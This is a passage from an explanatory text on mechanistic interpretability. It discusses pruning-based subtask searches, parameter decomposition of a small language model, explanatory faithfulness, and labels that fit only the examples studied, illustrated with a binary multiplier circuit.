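Researchers can test whether a network divides its task by looking for the connections that each subtask would need. Michael Lepori, Thomas Serre and Ellie Pavlick did this in *Break It Down* (2023) by *pruning*, which means removing connections. They chose a task with two subroutines and searched for a small set of connections that could perform one of them. When they removed these connections from the full network, it often lost that subroutine and kept the other, which suggested that it had separate parts for the two.

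This method requires researchers to guess the subroutines before they search. In *parameter decomposition*, they instead divide up the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and work out afterwards what each part does. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, which treats the parameters as a sum of *components*.

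A layer with two neurons that feed two others has four connection strengths, or weights. Each row of the first grid below gives the weights for one receiving neuron:

```
   4  -2         1   1         3  -3
   1   3    =    2   2    +   -1   1
```

The two components on the right add up to the original weights. One responds to the sum of the two incoming activations, and the other to their difference. If both activations are 1, the receiving neurons get 2 and 4. The difference is zero, so we could remove the component that responds to it without changing the result. If the activations are 1 and −1, the receiving neurons get 6 and −2, and we could instead remove the component that responds to the sum. Both components contribute to each of the four original weights.

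We could split the same grid in countless other ways. We could give each incoming neuron its own component, for instance, but the layer would then need both components for both inputs. To choose among these splits, Braun and colleagues require that the components add up to the network's parameters, that the network need as few of them as possible for any one input, and that each be as simple as possible. They think a component that meets these requirements should be called a *mechanism*. A mechanism can span many neurons and several layers. They suggest that if a network stores the fact that the sky is blue, we should be able to remove one component and change only the outputs that depend on that fact.

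The method estimates how strongly each component influences the output for a given input, runs the network with only the most influential ones, and adjusts the components until the result resembles the original output. Braun and colleagues tried it on three small networks whose mechanisms they already knew. One represented more features than it had neurons, another computed more functions than it had neurons, and a third spread such functions over several layers. The method recovered the mechanisms in all three with only a small error.

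It needed too many computing resources for large networks, since every component was as big as the whole network. Its successor, stochastic parameter decomposition, uses smaller components. Each belongs to a single grid of weights and responds to a single combination of activations, like the two components in the example. The method also removes components at random to find out which ones the network needs for a given input.

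In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) extended this approach to a complete language model and made the test harder to pass. If some pieces count as unused for an input, removing any selection of them, each partly or entirely, must leave the output nearly the same. Random removal tests only some selections, so they added a search for the selection that changes the output most.

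The test is this strict for two reasons. First, pieces can cancel each other out. If one piece adds 5 to a total and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the total, so both are in use. Second, a looser test would accept a lookup table. For each text in the training data, someone could invent a piece that produces the right output for that text, and call all the other pieces unused. The table would match the network perfectly but reveal nothing about how it works. The stricter test rejects it because the invented pieces interfere with one another when more than one is present.

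By this standard, the carry wire from half adder A matters only in the four multiplications that depend on it. We can use the standard to determine when a part matters, but not to determine that the wire's signal is a carry.

The method assumes that a network doesn't use all its mechanisms for every input. Braun and colleagues say that a network without this kind of modularity couldn't be decomposed. Their results suggest that the assumption is at least partly true of their four-layer, 67-million-parameter model. The decomposition used about 10,000 pieces, but only about 205 of them, or 2 percent, for the average token.

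Some pieces seem to have recognizable jobs. In one attention layer, two pieces together direct attention to recent tokens in several attention heads at once, and removing one of these pieces greatly reduces that attention. So a subtask can exist without having its own attention head or any other obvious unit of the network. This gives some support to Burnston's doubts about separate locations, but it doesn't support giving up on parts.

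Another piece is active mainly at the start of emoticons such as ":)". Braun and colleagues changed what this piece adds to the model's activations, and the model then completed emoticons as surprised faces, as they intended. This is good evidence for the label, though they admit they picked an unusually favorable case. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples produced the same change with fewer side effects.

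The decomposition is incomplete. When the model ran with only the pieces that seemed important, its predictions were no better than those of the original model after roughly 10 percent of its training. Harmful removals found by a short search changed the model's predictions moderately, but those found by a longer search ruined them, so some of the supposedly unused pieces must matter in some combinations. Braun and colleagues don't want perfect resistance to such searches, because a search can exploit faint interference between pieces that have nothing to do with the input. They say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much resistance is enough. For now, whether a part counts as irrelevant to a given output depends partly on how thoroughly someone searches for evidence that it matters.

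### A complete record with no task in it

If nobody can find subtasks in a network, a researcher can always describe what it did by recording the activation of every neuron at every step, along with the weights that produced it. For the multiplier, the corresponding record of 7 × 7 lists 27 signals: six inputs, nine outputs from the AND gates, and a carry and a sum bit from each of the six adders.

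This trace is complete and correct at that level of detail, but it doesn't mark where the first adder row begins or ends, or indicate that the row adds. Someone who also has the gate list can produce a trace for any other multiplication, but only by working through the circuit again.

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe the same situation in neural networks. Researchers know every weight exactly and can calculate every activation, yet they don't understand how the network does what it does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare these researchers to a biologist who knows every reaction in every cell of a body and the shape of every relevant molecule.

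By their definition, an explanation has *explanatory faithfulness* to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's activations, layer by layer. This is stricter than requiring the same outputs, and it would rule out the claim that the memory chip adds partial products. But a trace is perfectly faithful, because its intermediate values are the activations. Faithfulness can therefore rule out a false explanation without showing that a true one is useful.

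Ayonrinde and Jaburi also expect an explanation to be shorter than the data it explains, because it should exploit some regularity in the data. They add that being short isn't enough, since a compressed computer file is short but doesn't help anyone understand its contents. A trace is long even for Braun and colleagues' language model, which is tiny by current standards. The model's MLPs have 12,288 neurons, which alone account for 122,880 numbers in the trace of a ten-token sentence.

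A trace can still be useful. Comparing a trace of the broken multiplier with one of a working multiplier shows that the signal leaves half adder A at a high voltage and reaches full adder B at a low one. This locates the break but doesn't explain why the answer is 4 too small.

Failing to find subtasks doesn't show that a network has none. Each search covers only certain kinds of part, such as directions in the activations or pieces of a weight grid, and the network may divide its task in some other way. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *Principle of Explanatory Optimism* is the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalize. They argue that explaining networks by their inner mechanisms can't succeed unless this conjecture is true. They also accept that a network may have memorized some of its answers or rely on a collection of faulty heuristics, in which case an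 accurate account of its internal structure might not be very interesting.

Some useful descriptions fall between a subtask and a trace, such as Burnston's paths through a space of firing rates and McCoy and colleagues' formula. The formula is far shorter than a list of activations and correctly predicts the effects of most edits, but it doesn't assign a task to any part of the network.

### Labels that fit only the examples studied

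A label can mislead readers about a part's task, unlike a trace, which doesn't include a task. Braun and colleagues give a detailed example using the sentence "The princess lost her crown." After the first three words, their model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They looked for the smallest set of pieces that would make the same prediction with everything else removed, and found a set of only six.

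Four of the six pieces carry information about the word "princess", apparently that it is female, to the position of the next word. The other two respond to "lost" and favor a pronoun. Together the six give "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than in the full model. They even predict "her" after "The lady lost". Someone could easily conclude that this is how the model chooses the pronoun.

The stricter test shows that the six pieces are a badly incomplete explanation. Braun and colleagues kept the six fully active and searched for the selection of other pieces that would do the most damage if left in. The probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. The six can produce the right word, but they can't suppress other parts of the model that favor different words. When the researchers used the stricter test to choose the pieces, they needed 150. Even that set wasn't fully robust, since the worst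 selection they found reduced the probability to 0.443.

Labels on single pieces need similar caution. One of the four pieces that respond to "princess" is active for many female names and for texts about women, but also in some scientific contexts. Another pair of pieces seems to detect phrases such as "it is" by directing attention from the verb back to "it". In longer texts, the pair also links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. Someone who had seen only short examples would have chosen a label that overstated what the pair does.

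Braun and colleagues think the problem with the six pieces probably affects much of the research that looks for small subnetworks by removing everything else. It is less of a concern for Lepori, Serre and Pavlick's work, because they also removed the subnetwork and checked what the rest of the network could still do. But they didn't search for the combinations of removals that would have counted most against their conclusion.

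A researcher could make the same mistake with the multiplier by studying the first adder row only while the circuit multiplies by 0, 1, 4 or 5. In three-digit binary, all four numbers have 0 as their middle digit, so the second partial product is always zero. The row then outputs the number it received from the first partial product, and the researcher would conclude that the row copies that number.

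This label fits 36 of the 64 possible multiplications: the 32 the researcher studied, and the four in which the circuit multiplies 0 by 2, 3, 6 or 7. Interchange interventions wouldn't show that the label is wrong either if the researcher took all the values from these runs, because adding zero and copying give the same result. But when the circuit multiplies 6 by 3, the row receives 3 and 6. If the row copied the 3, the circuit would output 6. Instead, the row outputs 9, and the circuit correctly outputs 18.

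A researcher who thought of both labels could tell them apart by multiplying any number except 0 by 2 or 3. Someone who thought only of copying would have no particular reason to try this, and could collect more examples with a middle digit of 0 without learning anything new about the row.
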